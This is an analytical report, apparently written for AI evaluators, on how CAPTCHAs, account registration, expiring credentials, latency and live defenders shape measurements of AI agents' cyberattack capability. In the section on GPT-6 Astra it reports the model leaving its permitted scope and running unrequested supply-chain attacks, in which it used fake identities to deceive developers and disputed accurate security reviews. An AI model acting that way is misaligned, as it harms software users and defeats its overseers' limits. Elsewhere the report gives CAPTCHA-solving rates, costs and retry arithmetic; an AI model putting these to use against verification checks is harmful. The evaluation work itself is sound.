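One obstacle was the graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that they operated through a web page. ARTEMIS, which worked mainly by typing commands, had trouble with the page and found the flaw only after the researchers gave it hints. On another machine, the professionals gave up on an old server because modern browsers refused to load its page, but ARTEMIS got in because it didn't need a browser. A simulated network with one tidy web interface would probably not have shown either effect. ARTEMIS's trouble with the web page is also relevant to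 account registration, because sign-up forms are graphical too.

The other obstacles were mostly absent. The university gave every participant an account with a student's permissions, and the researchers supplied a virtual machine, so nobody had to register or pay for anything. The university's security staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "authentic defensive conditions were absent".

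This arrangement may have favoured the agents, even though it applied to people and agents alike. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once and started a new one whenever a scan turned up something interesting, which is likely to attract more attention than one person working. If so, real blocking would have hurt ARTEMIS more than its human competitors. Counting how many actions the staff had to approve for each participant would be an easy way to check.

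In its July 2026 runs, UK AISI gave agents live internet access, partly to bring conditions closer to a human attacker's, according to OpenAI. This put real registration pages, real maintainers and a suspicious public within the agents' reach. But the agents were supposed to attack only the simulated network, so they met those obstacles only in the 10 of 122 runs where they went beyond the test. The other 112 runs don't show whether an agent could have opened an account or deceived a maintainer. This kind of test measures obstacles only for models that leave the permitted scope, and a model that stays within it could be just as good at getting past them.

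### GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in a simulation

Evaluators can study the same behaviour more safely by simulating the internet, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The attacks were outside the task's scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed one after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only local systems were in scope.

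In these attacks, the model created fake identities, used them to deceive developers, and posted comments that disputed accurate security reviews. On the real internet, each fake identity would need an account, which might require an email address, a phone number or a CAPTCHA. It isn't clear that the simulated identities needed any of these. Help Net Security doesn't mention any registration checks, and while Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that creating identities often involves an email address and CAPTCHAs, this could easily be about the internet in general. It is safer to read 29.2% as the rate for an agent that can get an account whenever it wants one.

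If the simulation left out realistic registration checks, the 29.2% success rate needs adjusting for an agent working alone. If real registration succeeded half the time, independently of everything else, the rate would fall to 14.6%. If it succeeded one time in ten, the rate would fall to 2.9%. The rate needs no adjustment for an attacker who already owns a few suitable accounts. If the simulation did include realistic checks, the 29.2% already accounts for them and is a much more alarming estimate of what the model could do unaided.

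A second complication works in the other direction. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the rate depends on how often the model was willing to attempt one as well as on how often it could succeed. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect restraint, inability or both. A criminal who told GPT-6 Astra to attack could well succeed more than 29.2% of the time, at least if the model's safeguards were off. The published percentage is therefore a poor estimate of either unaided or assisted capability. To measure both, UK AISI would have to instruct the model to carry out the attack and record how often it succeeded with and without the registration step.

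UK AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. The result also depends on how suspicious the simulated code reviewer is, as in the simulations of the Mythos 5 incidents. Punto Informatico reports that the reviewer approved the malicious code after the model had built trust through harmless contributions and supportive comments from other false identities. The real maintainer refused Mythos 5's code in July, but that case involved a different model and a different project, so it doesn't prove that the simulated reviewer was too gullible.

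### Why evaluators leave obstacles out

Some omissions are deliberate. Ghanem said that UK AISI's cyber team, besides assuming initial access, had largely stopped running human studies of phishing and fraud. The team still considered these serious risks, but thought the evidence about them was already good and its skills were more useful elsewhere.

Repeatability is another reason. A CTF task stays the same from year to year, so evaluators can use it to compare old and new models. A real website may change its registration checks between tests, so a better score could mean that the model has improved or that the website has become easier. Live tests are also hard to run often enough to get a large sample. Lin and colleagues had too few participants to test most differences statistically, and they plan to build copies of the network that other researchers can run repeatedly.

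The law also limits live tests. Lin and colleagues could attack the university's network because its disclosure policy protected good-faith testers, though it prohibited destructive actions. Email providers and phone companies have given evaluators no such permission. Having an agent open false accounts with them as a test would usually break their terms and might break the law.

Even an authorised test can harm uninvolved people. Lin and colleagues note that a large network scan can slow down important services much as a deliberate attack does, and that testing an exploit can delete or expose data. To reduce these risks, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could end a session, while a member of the IT department monitored the network, so each run took a lot of staff time. UK AISI's July tests had no agreement with the maintainers and users whom the agents targeted.

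Realistic simulations avoid most of the harm but take a lot of work to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Ghanem thinks good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he considers a better use of their time.

A simulated obstacle may also be easier or harder than the one it copies. A faulty router made the Zero Energy range easier to get into than its designers intended, but the range had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. Without users, there was no employee who might notice something odd or give away a password. In a sandbox without internet access, an agent can't buy a phone number or hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA, so it may fail at something that would cost a criminal a few dollars. Separate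 benchmarks test CAPTCHAs in isolation, but they don't measure how CAPTCHAs affect a whole attack.

The table below shows which obstacles could have affected the agent's result in each test. "Unclear" means the accounts discussed above don't settle the question. Expiring credentials are the most neglected obstacle, since none of these accounts describes a test designed to measure their effect.

| Test | Verification barriers | Expiring credentials | Execution latency | Missing resources | Defenders |
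|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical CTF | No | Rarely | Only with a time limit | No | No |
| PACEbench | No | Unclear | No, limit is on steps | No | Firewall, on three challenges |
| Attack/defence CTF | No | Unclear | Yes, 15-minute matches | No | One AI agent per machine |
| The Last Ones | No | Unclear | No, limit is on tokens | No, access supplied | No |
| Zero Energy | No | Unclear | Recorded, but nobody could exploit it | No | Automated endpoint protection only |
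| GPT-6 Astra supply-chain simulation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Simulated code reviewer |
| ARTEMIS study | No, accounts issued | Unclear | Yes, first 10 hours scored | No | Real staff, who approved flagged actions |
| UK AISI's live-internet runs | Real, but only outside the permitted scope | Unclear | Yes, when real people could respond | Real, but only outside the permitted scope | Real maintainers and members of the public, outside the permitted scope |

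## How well do agents pass human-verification checks, and at what cost?

Most cyber tests leave out verification barriers, so the best measurements come from separate CAPTCHA benchmarks. The strongest general agents tested in 2026 could solve many common puzzles for less than a dollar each. They did much worse when they had to work quickly on a live page, or when the page also checked how they moved the cursor and clicked.

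### What a verification system checks

A website may check the answer to a puzzle, the browser's behaviour and history, or whether the user controls an email address or phone number. Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, combines puzzles with browser checks. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) explain in *Robot Visions* that it gives each session a reputation score based on the browser's characteristics, cookies and history. In version 2, users with a high score tick a box and pass immediately, while others have to pick out images of objects such as fire hydrants. Version 3 normally shows no puzzle. It gives the website a score between 0 (highly suspicious) and 1 (very likely human), and the site's owner sets the passing score.

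The same agent might therefore pass without seeing a puzzle in one browser and face a long series of puzzles in another. Evaluators who want to measure puzzle-solving need to control for this. Sivakorn and Gottlieb started every session in a fresh browser with no history and no Google login, so reCAPTCHA consistently showed them puzzles.

Confirmation by email or phone mostly tests whether an agent has an email address or phone number, not how skilled it is. None of the benchmarks discussed below measures how often an agent can get one for itself, so the PyPI run is still the best evidence.

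Evaluators also have to decide whether a pass means solving one puzzle, clearing one session that may include several puzzles, or completing one registration. The same solver can have very different success rates on each, especially if the site allows retries or sets a time limit.

### Measured pass rates

Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave saved reCAPTCHA puzzles to Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The model solved 191 of 200 puzzles (95.5%) that showed nine separate images in a 3×3 grid, but only 101 of 200 (50.5%) that showed a single photograph divided into a 4×4 grid. An answer counted only if the model chose every correct square and no others. Most of the mistakes on the 4×4 grids were at the edges of objects, where people also disagree, and the live service seems to accept some ambiguous answers, so the strict scoring may understate how well the model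 would do in practice.

The study also tested an automated solver built from two small vision models that run on an ordinary laptop. These models were worse at the saved puzzles, solving 58% of 662 3×3 grids and 43.5% of 338 4×4 grids. But the solver passed 463 of 500 live sessions (92.6%), some of them on real login pages. It could attempt up to 20 puzzles per session, and successful sessions took a median of three puzzles. The solver also used measures meant to make its browser look less automated, so the 92.6% pass rate doesn't measure vision alone.

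Specialised models could solve image puzzles well before general agents could. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich used YOLOv8, a specialised vision model, to solve 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges in 2024. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, the researchers trained one part of their system on about 14,000 labelled images, and that part could recognise only 13 kinds of object. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a general agent could do in 2024.

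General agents were still poor at CAPTCHAs in early 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle, including some that required counting or dragging. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, compared with 93.3% for people. Each agent was apparently given one puzzle of each type, in which case 40% is eight puzzles.

Later that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's live demonstration page for reCAPTCHA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. There were 75 trials in total, so if each model had 25, the best two differed by one success.

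*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, gave eight agents ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on clean pages and 79% when the pages had distracting content around the puzzle. On harder versions of five of the types, it solved 62%. On eight of the types, it solved 88% when only the answer counted, but only 24% when its actions also had to support the answer.

| Test | Check | Solver | Pass rate | Sample |
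|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | 20 puzzle types | o3 agent | 40% | Apparently 20 puzzles |
| Roundtable, late 2025 | Live reCAPTCHA demonstration | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | About 25 trials |
| Roundtable, late 2025 | Live reCAPTCHA demonstration | GPT-5 | 28% | About 25 trials |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Ten puzzle types, answer only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | Not given |
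| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight puzzle types, answer and actions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | Not given |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight puzzle types, answer and actions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | Not given |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September 2026 | Saved 3×3 grids | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.5% | 200 puzzles |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September 2026 | Saved 4×4 grids | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.5% | 200 puzzles |
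| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September 2026 | Live reCAPTCHA sessions | Two small vision models | 92.6% | 500 sessions |

People fail some of these checks too. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), they passed 88% of 3×3 grids and 74% of full-image grids. A small model trained for the benchmark passed 96% of the 3×3 grids and 35% of the full-image grids. *CAPTURE* (2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 25 kinds of CAPTCHA from 31 vendors and found the models were still less accurate than people.

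### Why puzzle scores don't predict success in a live session

A live session can be easier to pass than a single puzzle because the agent can often try again. Sivakorn and Gottlieb give the example of a solver that gets 43.5% of puzzles right and needs only one success, which has a 94% chance (1 − 0.565^5) of passing within five independent attempts. Retries help explain why their small models did so well in live sessions despite mediocre scores on saved puzzles.

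Time limits have the opposite effect. A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without a submission. Sonnet 5 took an average of 38 seconds on a 3×3 grid and 84 seconds on a 4×4 grid, and its slowest puzzle took 277 seconds. Some 3×3 puzzles replace each correct image with a new one until no matching images are left. Three rounds at 38 seconds would take about 115 seconds, almost the whole limit.

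When Sivakorn and Gottlieb tried Sonnet 5 on live sessions, every failure was a timeout rather than a wrong answer, but they ran too few sessions to report a success rate. A model that gets half of the saved 4×4 grids wrong would probably give some wrong answers in a longer live test too, even with more lenient marking.

The agent also has to keep track of what it has done. In Roundtable's test, agents often treated new images as a sign that they had made a mistake, and tried to undo their earlier clicks. GPT-5 repeatedly clicked and unclicked the same squares, which contributed to its many timeouts. One agent in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* was supposed to drag a jigsaw piece into place, but pressed the submit button without moving it.

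Together, these problems can cause a low success rate even when an agent reads the images well. Suppose it reads them correctly in 95% of sessions, keeps track of its actions in 70%, and finishes in time in 50%. If these are independent, it passes 33% of sessions, and reading the images perfectly would raise that to only 35%. Real failures probably aren't independent, since an agent that loses track also tends to run out of time. Even so, a benchmark that measures only the answers would miss most of the difficulty.

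Song and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per puzzle, about ten times as long as a reCAPTCHA session lasts, so some of the 90% of puzzles that Opus 4.6 solved on clean pages may have taken too long to pass on a real site.

#### Checks on behaviour

The fall from 88% to 24% in the same benchmark came from checks on how the agent reached its answer, such as whether a drag was continuous and whether clicks were implausibly regular. On slider puzzles, Opus 4.6's score fell from 98% to 10%. The scaffold partly determines how the mouse moves, so the same model might score higher with a different scaffold. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks don't reproduce a commercial bot detector. The experiment is good evidence that a correct answer may not be enough to pass, but the 24% is a poor estimate of how often the agent would pass on any particular website.

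*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) similarly found that people and agents had statistically indistinguishable scores on two types of image grid, but the order in which they clicked the squares reliably separated agents from people.

Commercial detectors catch many bots, but it's unclear how many AI agents they catch. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five invisible detectors on 150 bot sessions each, and they caught between 33% and 87%. A third of the sessions used AI agents, but the published percentages combine them with simpler bots. The best detector missed about 20 sessions. If all of those used AI agents, it missed about 40% of the AI agent sessions.

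Roundtable also didn't measure how often the detectors flagged real people, so a detector that flagged everybody would have scored 100%. Roundtable's own detector got the best score.

### The price of a person and the price of persistence

An attacker can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of relying on an agent. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) examined five solving services, four of which advertised human workers. According to online statistics from the industry, workers earned $0.26 per thousand text CAPTCHAs and $1 per thousand image CAPTCHAs. Customers pay more because the service takes a share, and harder puzzles cost more.

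Sonnet 5 was far more expensive. It used an average of 272,000 tokens on each 3×3 grid and 617,000 on each 4×4 grid, which cost $0.15 and $0.27 respectively. Allowing for wrong answers, each correct 3×3 grid cost about $0.16 and each correct 4×4 grid about $0.53, or roughly 160 and 530 times what a worker earns for one image puzzle. Even if customers paid five times the worker's wage, Sonnet 5 would cost at least 30 times as much as a person.

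People may be faster, too. An older study cited by United Nations University found that people took an average of 9.8 seconds to solve visual CAPTCHAs. A solving service would need extra time to send the puzzle to a worker and return the answer.

But an agent doesn't have to cost this much. Much of Sonnet 5's bill was overhead, because Claude Code reprocesses the conversation so far at every step. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite an earlier agent based on GPT-4o that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per success. Their own small models had no per-puzzle fee. Human solvers are therefore much cheaper than a general agent working alone, but they may no longer be the cheapest option.

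Costs also rise when an agent keeps failing. Sivakorn and Gottlieb estimate that a session in which Sonnet 5 failed after 20 puzzles would cost between $2 and $13. At an assumed 1 to 10 cents per action, the roughly 1,300 actions that Mythos 5 needed to publish on PyPI would have cost $13 to $130. A solving service would have saved only part of this, because many of those actions had nothing to do with puzzles.

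Passing human-verification checks adds little to the cost of a single serious attack. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, and solving three 4×4 grids at Sonnet 5's prices would have added 80 cents.

### Stopping one account and stopping thousands

Website owners often use CAPTCHAs to prevent bulk abuse, such as spam from thousands of fake accounts. A supply-chain attacker may need only one or two accounts, so a CAPTCHA can prevent bulk abuse and still fail to stop this attacker.

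An agent that passes a check 5% of the time has a 95% chance of getting at least one account within 60 attempts, if it can keep trying and each attempt is independent. Getting 1,000 accounts would take about 20,000 attempts on average, which would cost $5,400 at 27 cents each and give the site many more chances to notice. United Nations University considers the most effective defence at present to be limiting the number of attempts from one address, together with using the address's reputation. Such limits are a serious problem for a spammer but may not affect somebody who needs one account.

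*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* argues that even a 50% success rate for machines is a critical failure, because one breach may be enough to reach sensitive data. This is right for a check that protects something valuable from a single intruder, but too strict for one meant to make mass registration expensive.

CAPTCHAs can make mass registration only so expensive, because people have to be able to solve them and an attacker can always hire people to do it. If each account required three image puzzles, the workers' wages for 1,000 accounts would be about $3, compared with $450 to $800 for Sonnet 5 at its average cost per attempt.

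Retries also help less than the calculation suggests if the agent fails for the same reason every time. When Song and colleagues checked Opus 4.6's actions, it passed 60% of the board-rearranging puzzles and none of the puzzles that required restoring a scrambled image. Its average of 24% is a poor estimate of its pass rate on either type. On a website that used only scrambled images, further attempts might never succeed.

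### Do pass rates rise, and do defenders respond?

Pass rates on unchanged puzzles have risen quickly. In a May 2025 test by Luo and colleagues, only two of nine models solved any "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps squares to complete a line. By February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reported that leading models solved 80–90% of them.

Agents may have made similar progress on reCAPTCHA's 4×4 grids. None of Roundtable's three models solved more than 2% of them in late 2025, while Sonnet 5 solved 50.5% in September 2026. Part of the increase probably comes from an easier test, since Sonnet 5 only had to identify the correct squares in a saved image, while Roundtable's agents had to click them on a live page.

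Defenders can respond by redesigning the puzzles. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed an animal-selection puzzle to require precise location and counting, and leading models' success rate fell from more than 95% to 0%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* introduced 27 new types of puzzle. People solved nearly all of the puzzles, while agents scored in single digits.

These drops are impressive, but they don't show that the new puzzles will stay hard for agents. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* tested candidate puzzles on models and kept the types that agents found difficult, so similar agents were expected to score low. The redesigned animal puzzle is a single example, tested on models from 2025, but its success suggests that a website can regain an advantage with fairly little effort, at least for a while. Evaluators shouldn't assume that an agent that passes today's checks will pass next year's,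 or that one that fails today will keep failing.

Defenders can't make puzzles harder indefinitely, because they must also let people through. United Nations University cites one case from 2011 in which a sign-up form's completion rate rose from 48% to 64% after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible checks. A company may prefer tolerating some bots to losing that many customers.

This is one reason to expect sites to rely more on checks of reputation and behaviour, which can screen most visitors without interrupting them. Sivakorn and Gottlieb say reCAPTCHA is already moving in this direction, although it still uses image puzzles when it is unsure about a visitor. They think visual puzzles may no longer be useful. If they are right, a benchmark of saved puzzles will become less informative about real registration, even if agents' scores on it keep rising.

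## How do slow execution and expiring credentials change the odds of success?

On live CAPTCHAs, agents sometimes failed because the session expired, even when they could recognise the images. Any login or registration step with a deadline can cause the same problem. Because the agent has to finish before the deadline, a fairly small change in its execution latency can have a large effect on its success rate.

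### Where an agent's time goes

During each action, the model must process the task history and write its next command, and its tools must run. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the model's share of this time as the delay before the first token plus the number of output tokens divided by the output speed. With a one-second delay and a speed of 50 tokens per second, a 200-token reply takes 5 seconds and a 5,000-token reply takes 101 seconds. An agent that reasons at length before every click could use up a two-minute session in one or two actions.

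Agents' speeds vary widely. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in September 2026, with replies capped at between 48 and 1,536 tokens. The median call took 4.23 seconds, and a simple web request standing in for a tool call took 0.97 seconds. Together they take about 5.2 seconds, so an agent working at that speed could take 23 actions in two minutes. Mythos 5 probably averaged between 19 and 65 seconds per action in its PyPI run, which would allow about two to six actions in the same time. One of the agents in *OSWorld-Human* (2025), which operated a computer through its graphical interface, took 54 steps and roughly 80 minutes to do one task. That is about a minute and a half per step, so it could have completed only one step in two minutes.

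Rereading the history usually takes less time than writing, because a model reads tokens much faster than it produces them. *Held While Waiting* therefore treats latency as a function of output length. *OSWorld-Human*, however, attributes its agents' slow calls to long inputs, so the time rereading takes probably depends on the model and on how the provider runs it. Summarising the history is slow because the model has to write the summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI team (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) set its scaffold to summarise the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a 3,000-token summary would take a minute. If the agent had to write the summary between receiving a login code and entering it, the code might expire.

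Tools, servers and the scaffold take up the rest of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took 13% to 48% of the total time, and the scaffold up to 9%. In the coding agents that *AgentCgroup* (2026) examined, the model took 40–45% of the time and tools took 13–24%, with most of the remainder spent starting up. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that the main model took less than half of the time in five of the ten applications it examined. None of these studies measured cyberattacks, and the shares vary too much to estimate in general how much a faster model would speed up an agent.

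Averages also hide occasional long delays. *SPORK* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds but 5% took 70 seconds or more. If a step required ten such calls and the delays were independent, the chance of at least one delay that long would be 40%. Such a delay would use up more than half the life of a credential that expires after two minutes.

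### The chance of finishing before a credential expires

Websites make credentials expire to limit how long a stolen or intercepted one is useful. A short-lived code also gives some evidence that whoever enters it currently controls the phone or email address, and ending old sessions means the server doesn't have to track abandoned ones. Designers normally set time limits for human users, so an agent that is slower than the expected user can fail without making a mistake.

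The odds follow from a simple model. Suppose a step takes a random time T, the credential lasts for time t, and the agent does the step correctly with probability q. If speed and correctness are independent, the chance of success per attempt is:

p = q × P(T ≤ t)

If the attempts are also independent of one another, the agent needs 1/p of them on average.

The figures in this example are invented to show how much speed matters. The credential lasts 120 seconds, and the agent does the step correctly half the time. T has a lognormal distribution, a common choice for durations because it allows a few very long ones. The standard deviation of the logarithm of T is 0.4, so about two-thirds of the values of T fall between 0.67 and 1.49 times the median.

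| Median time for the step | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 1.1% | 0.5% | 182 | 10% |
| 150 seconds | 29% | 14% | 7 | 96% |
| 75 seconds | 88% | 44% | 2.3 | over 99.9% |
| 37.5 seconds | 99.8% | 50% | 2 | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who gave the 300-second agent 20 attempts would probably see it fail every time, and might conclude that it can't register an account. If the agent were twice as fast but no better at the task itself, it would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts. Doubling its speed again would raise its chance of success from 37% to 82% on a site that allows only three attempts. Further increases in speed would make little difference, because the agent's mistakes would then be the main cause of failure.

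The results depend on the spread as well as the median. If the spread were 1 instead of 0.4, the chance per attempt would be 21% for the 150-second agent and 34% for the 75-second agent. A wider spread helps a slow agent, which occasionally finishes before the credential expires, and hurts a fast one. The long delays in *SPORK* suggest that 0.4 may be too small for a step that relies on outside websites.

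A faster model doesn't shorten the part of a step spent running tools, either. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* found that tools took up to 48% of the time, with the highest share on a benchmark of command-line tasks. If tools took 48% of a 150-second step, doubling the speed of everything else would reduce the median step time to 111 seconds and raise the chance of success to 29%, compared with 44% if the tools also ran twice as fast.

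Correctness and speed are also unrelated in the model, but extra reasoning often improves accuracy and takes more time. Suppose longer reasoning raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 but doubles the median time from 75 to 150 seconds. The chance of success per attempt then falls from 44% to 23%. Roundtable similarly concluded from GPT-5's timeouts on reCAPTCHA that "more reasoning isn't always better". Roundtable may have contributed to those timeouts by instructing every agent to double-check its answer in a separate step before submitting it.

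The settings that give a model its best score on a capture-the-flag task could give it its worst score on a registration form. McFadyen and colleagues set their models to high reasoning effort and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, which is a sensible way to find out which problems a model can solve. But at 50 tokens per second, a call that used all 16,000 tokens would take more than five minutes.

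### When trying again doesn't help

An agent that requests a code and then spends four minutes planning will probably do the same on its next attempt, so the average number of attempts can be misleading. The agent has to discover that it is too slow before it can try to speed up, and the error message may not help, because a website can show similar errors for expired and wrong codes.

Suppose the agent has no chance of success until it diagnoses the problem, and a 44% chance per attempt afterwards. If the diagnosis takes 30 failed attempts, the agent needs about 32 attempts on average, and luck affects only the last two or so. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would see ten failures. If they treated these as independent, they would conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 26%, even though it would rise to 44% after 20 more attempts.

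When credentials expire before a slow agent can use them, how soon the agent diagnoses the problem matters more than how many times it tries. This fits press accounts of the Mythos 5 run, in which the model reportedly kept losing its registration tokens until it acted faster. Evaluators could record when the agent first identifies the time limit as the cause of its failures and how often it succeeds after that, which may be a better measure than the overall success rate. A person reading the log might identify the cause within minutes.

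Failures can cluster in particular set-ups, as evidence from outside cybersecurity shows. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks in 432 set-ups, running each set-up five times on each task. On a task estimating the distances of galaxies, agents submitted an answer in time in 76.3% of runs. If each run had independently had that chance of finishing, all five runs would have failed to finish in about 0.07% of set-ups, but this happened in 5.1%. Some clustering was inevitable because the set-ups deliberately varied, including in how much time the agent had. Still, an evaluator testing one of the set-ups that failed all five times would have learned more by changing it than by running it a sixth time.

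### Budgets in tokens, actions and clock time

Whether latency affects a test score depends partly on the kind of budget. If two companies offer the same model, one at 40 tokens per second and the other at 80, a step that requires 6,000 tokens takes about 150 seconds with the slower company and 75 with the faster one, not counting the time tools take to run. In the invented example above, the same model would succeed 14% of the time with the slower company and 44% with the faster one.

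These two agents both use 6,000 tokens, so a token budget can't distinguish between them, and neither can an action budget. Latency affects the score under these budgets only if the environment changes as time passes, such as when a session expires or a defender responds. Most capture-the-flag tasks and ranges don't change this way.

A limit on clock time does capture latency. Wiedmann and colleagues set their agents' limits in minutes (5, 10 or 20) because a single step could be anything from reading a file to training a model. For the largest of the three main models, more time raised both the share of runs that finished and the quality of the answers. The two smaller models also finished more often, but their answers were worse on average, perhaps because they had longer to pursue a bad approach. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected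 the score more than any other setting they varied.

Under a clock-time budget, an agent's score also depends on the evaluator's hardware and how busy the model's provider is that day. A low score might improve next month just because the provider bought more chips. It makes sense to remove such delays from a test of best-case capability, as McFadyen and colleagues did by rerunning any attempt in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes. But a real attacker can't always rerun an attempt, so the same delays may belong in an estimate of what the agent can do unaided.

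Each kind of budget can also make an agent seem to have reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that when performance seems to stop improving with more computation, the cause may be a cap on turns or a timeout. They allowed up to 50 million tokens per capture-the-flag task, and some models kept improving well beyond the budgets that other evaluators typically use. To compare published tests that state their limits in different units, they estimated how many tokens an agent would have used when it reached another test's cap on turns or minutes. Evaluators could also report how many minutes a token budget lasted, so that readers could compare an agent's pace with the length of a login session.

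#### Human hours are not agent hours

Evaluators often describe a task by how long it would take a person. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure roughly indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It is only rough because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

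The agent's own time could vary widely. If 5% of the 2.5 million tokens were output and the model wrote 50 tokens per second, writing would take about 42 minutes. If half were output, it would take nearly seven hours. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra typically took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra, although the task would have taken a human expert the same time in both cases.

A growing time horizon is weak evidence that agents are getting better at meeting deadlines, because a newer model might solve longer tasks by reasoning more and so take longer over each action.

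### When speed favours the attacker

Latency can handicap agents, but they are also faster than people at many tasks. *AIRTBench* (2025) found that agents solved AI-security challenges in minutes, while people took hours on average. The size of this gap is doubtful, because the average human time for one challenge was 2,440 hours, more than 100 days, which presumably includes long periods away from the challenge. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI solved competition challenges 37% faster than elite human teams. This advantage is more believable, although the figure appears to come from CAI's makers.

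Agents can also work at all hours and on many targets at once. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous agents could attack thousands of organisations in parallel and shorten preparations that now take months, leaving defenders less time to respond. They cite a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and the agents did 80–90% of the work. The campaign is good evidence that agents can handle many targets at once, but it doesn't show that they were quick at any particular step.

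Running more agents increases the number of attempts per hour without making any attempt faster. With the invented figures above, ten copies of the 150-second agent would have a 79% chance that at least one succeeds on its first try. Ten copies of the 300-second agent would have a 5% chance, or no chance if they all shared a habit that made them too slow every time. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting effort between parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent had to build on earlier work in the same environment, as most cyberattacks require.

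In the university penetration test that Lin and colleagues ran, ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours with an average of 2.82 sub-agents running at once, yet it typically went longer between findings than the human professionals did. Lin and colleagues interpret the long gaps as a sign that ARTEMIS could sustain extended work, but the gaps could equally mean that it was slow. Other agents in the study stopped early, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finished in under 20 minutes.

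#### A race against a defender

Against a defender, an agent's success depends on finishing before somebody notices and responds. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* by running an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a defending agent. In one scenario, modelled on two organisations, the undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions to gain control. When a defender was present, it detected the attacker in 32 minutes and contained it in 48 minutes. The attacker had compromised nothing when the researchers ended the run after almost seven hours. It would have had to work dozens of times faster to take control before being contained.

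Defenders can also invalidate credentials before they expire. In a scenario modelled on a company network, an attacker facing no defender took 4 hours 11 minutes to gain control. When an Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords, the attacker took 12 hours 9 minutes and compromised 6 machines instead of 11. A smaller defending model that did not change the passwords delayed the attacker by only about half an hour. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute most of the longer delay to the password changes. This is plausible, but each condition was run only once or twice, and the defenders differed in other ways.

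The defenders had advantages that a real security team might lack. In these two scenarios, they started 30 minutes before the attacker and had administrators' passwords and full documentation of the network. On another range, defenders stopped the attacker completely within a 60-minute limit, but on the larger of that range's two networks they did so by making every server unreachable. Few companies could keep operating that way, so the attacker's zero score on that network is weak evidence of how it would do against a defender who has to keep the business running.

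## Does failing at an obstacle show that a model cannot carry out the attack?

Failing at an obstacle usually does not, by itself, show that a model cannot carry out the attack. The agent may lack an ability that the attack requires, or it may have the ability but fail because of something in the test set-up or because it ended the attempt early. A pass-or-fail score is the same in all of these cases.

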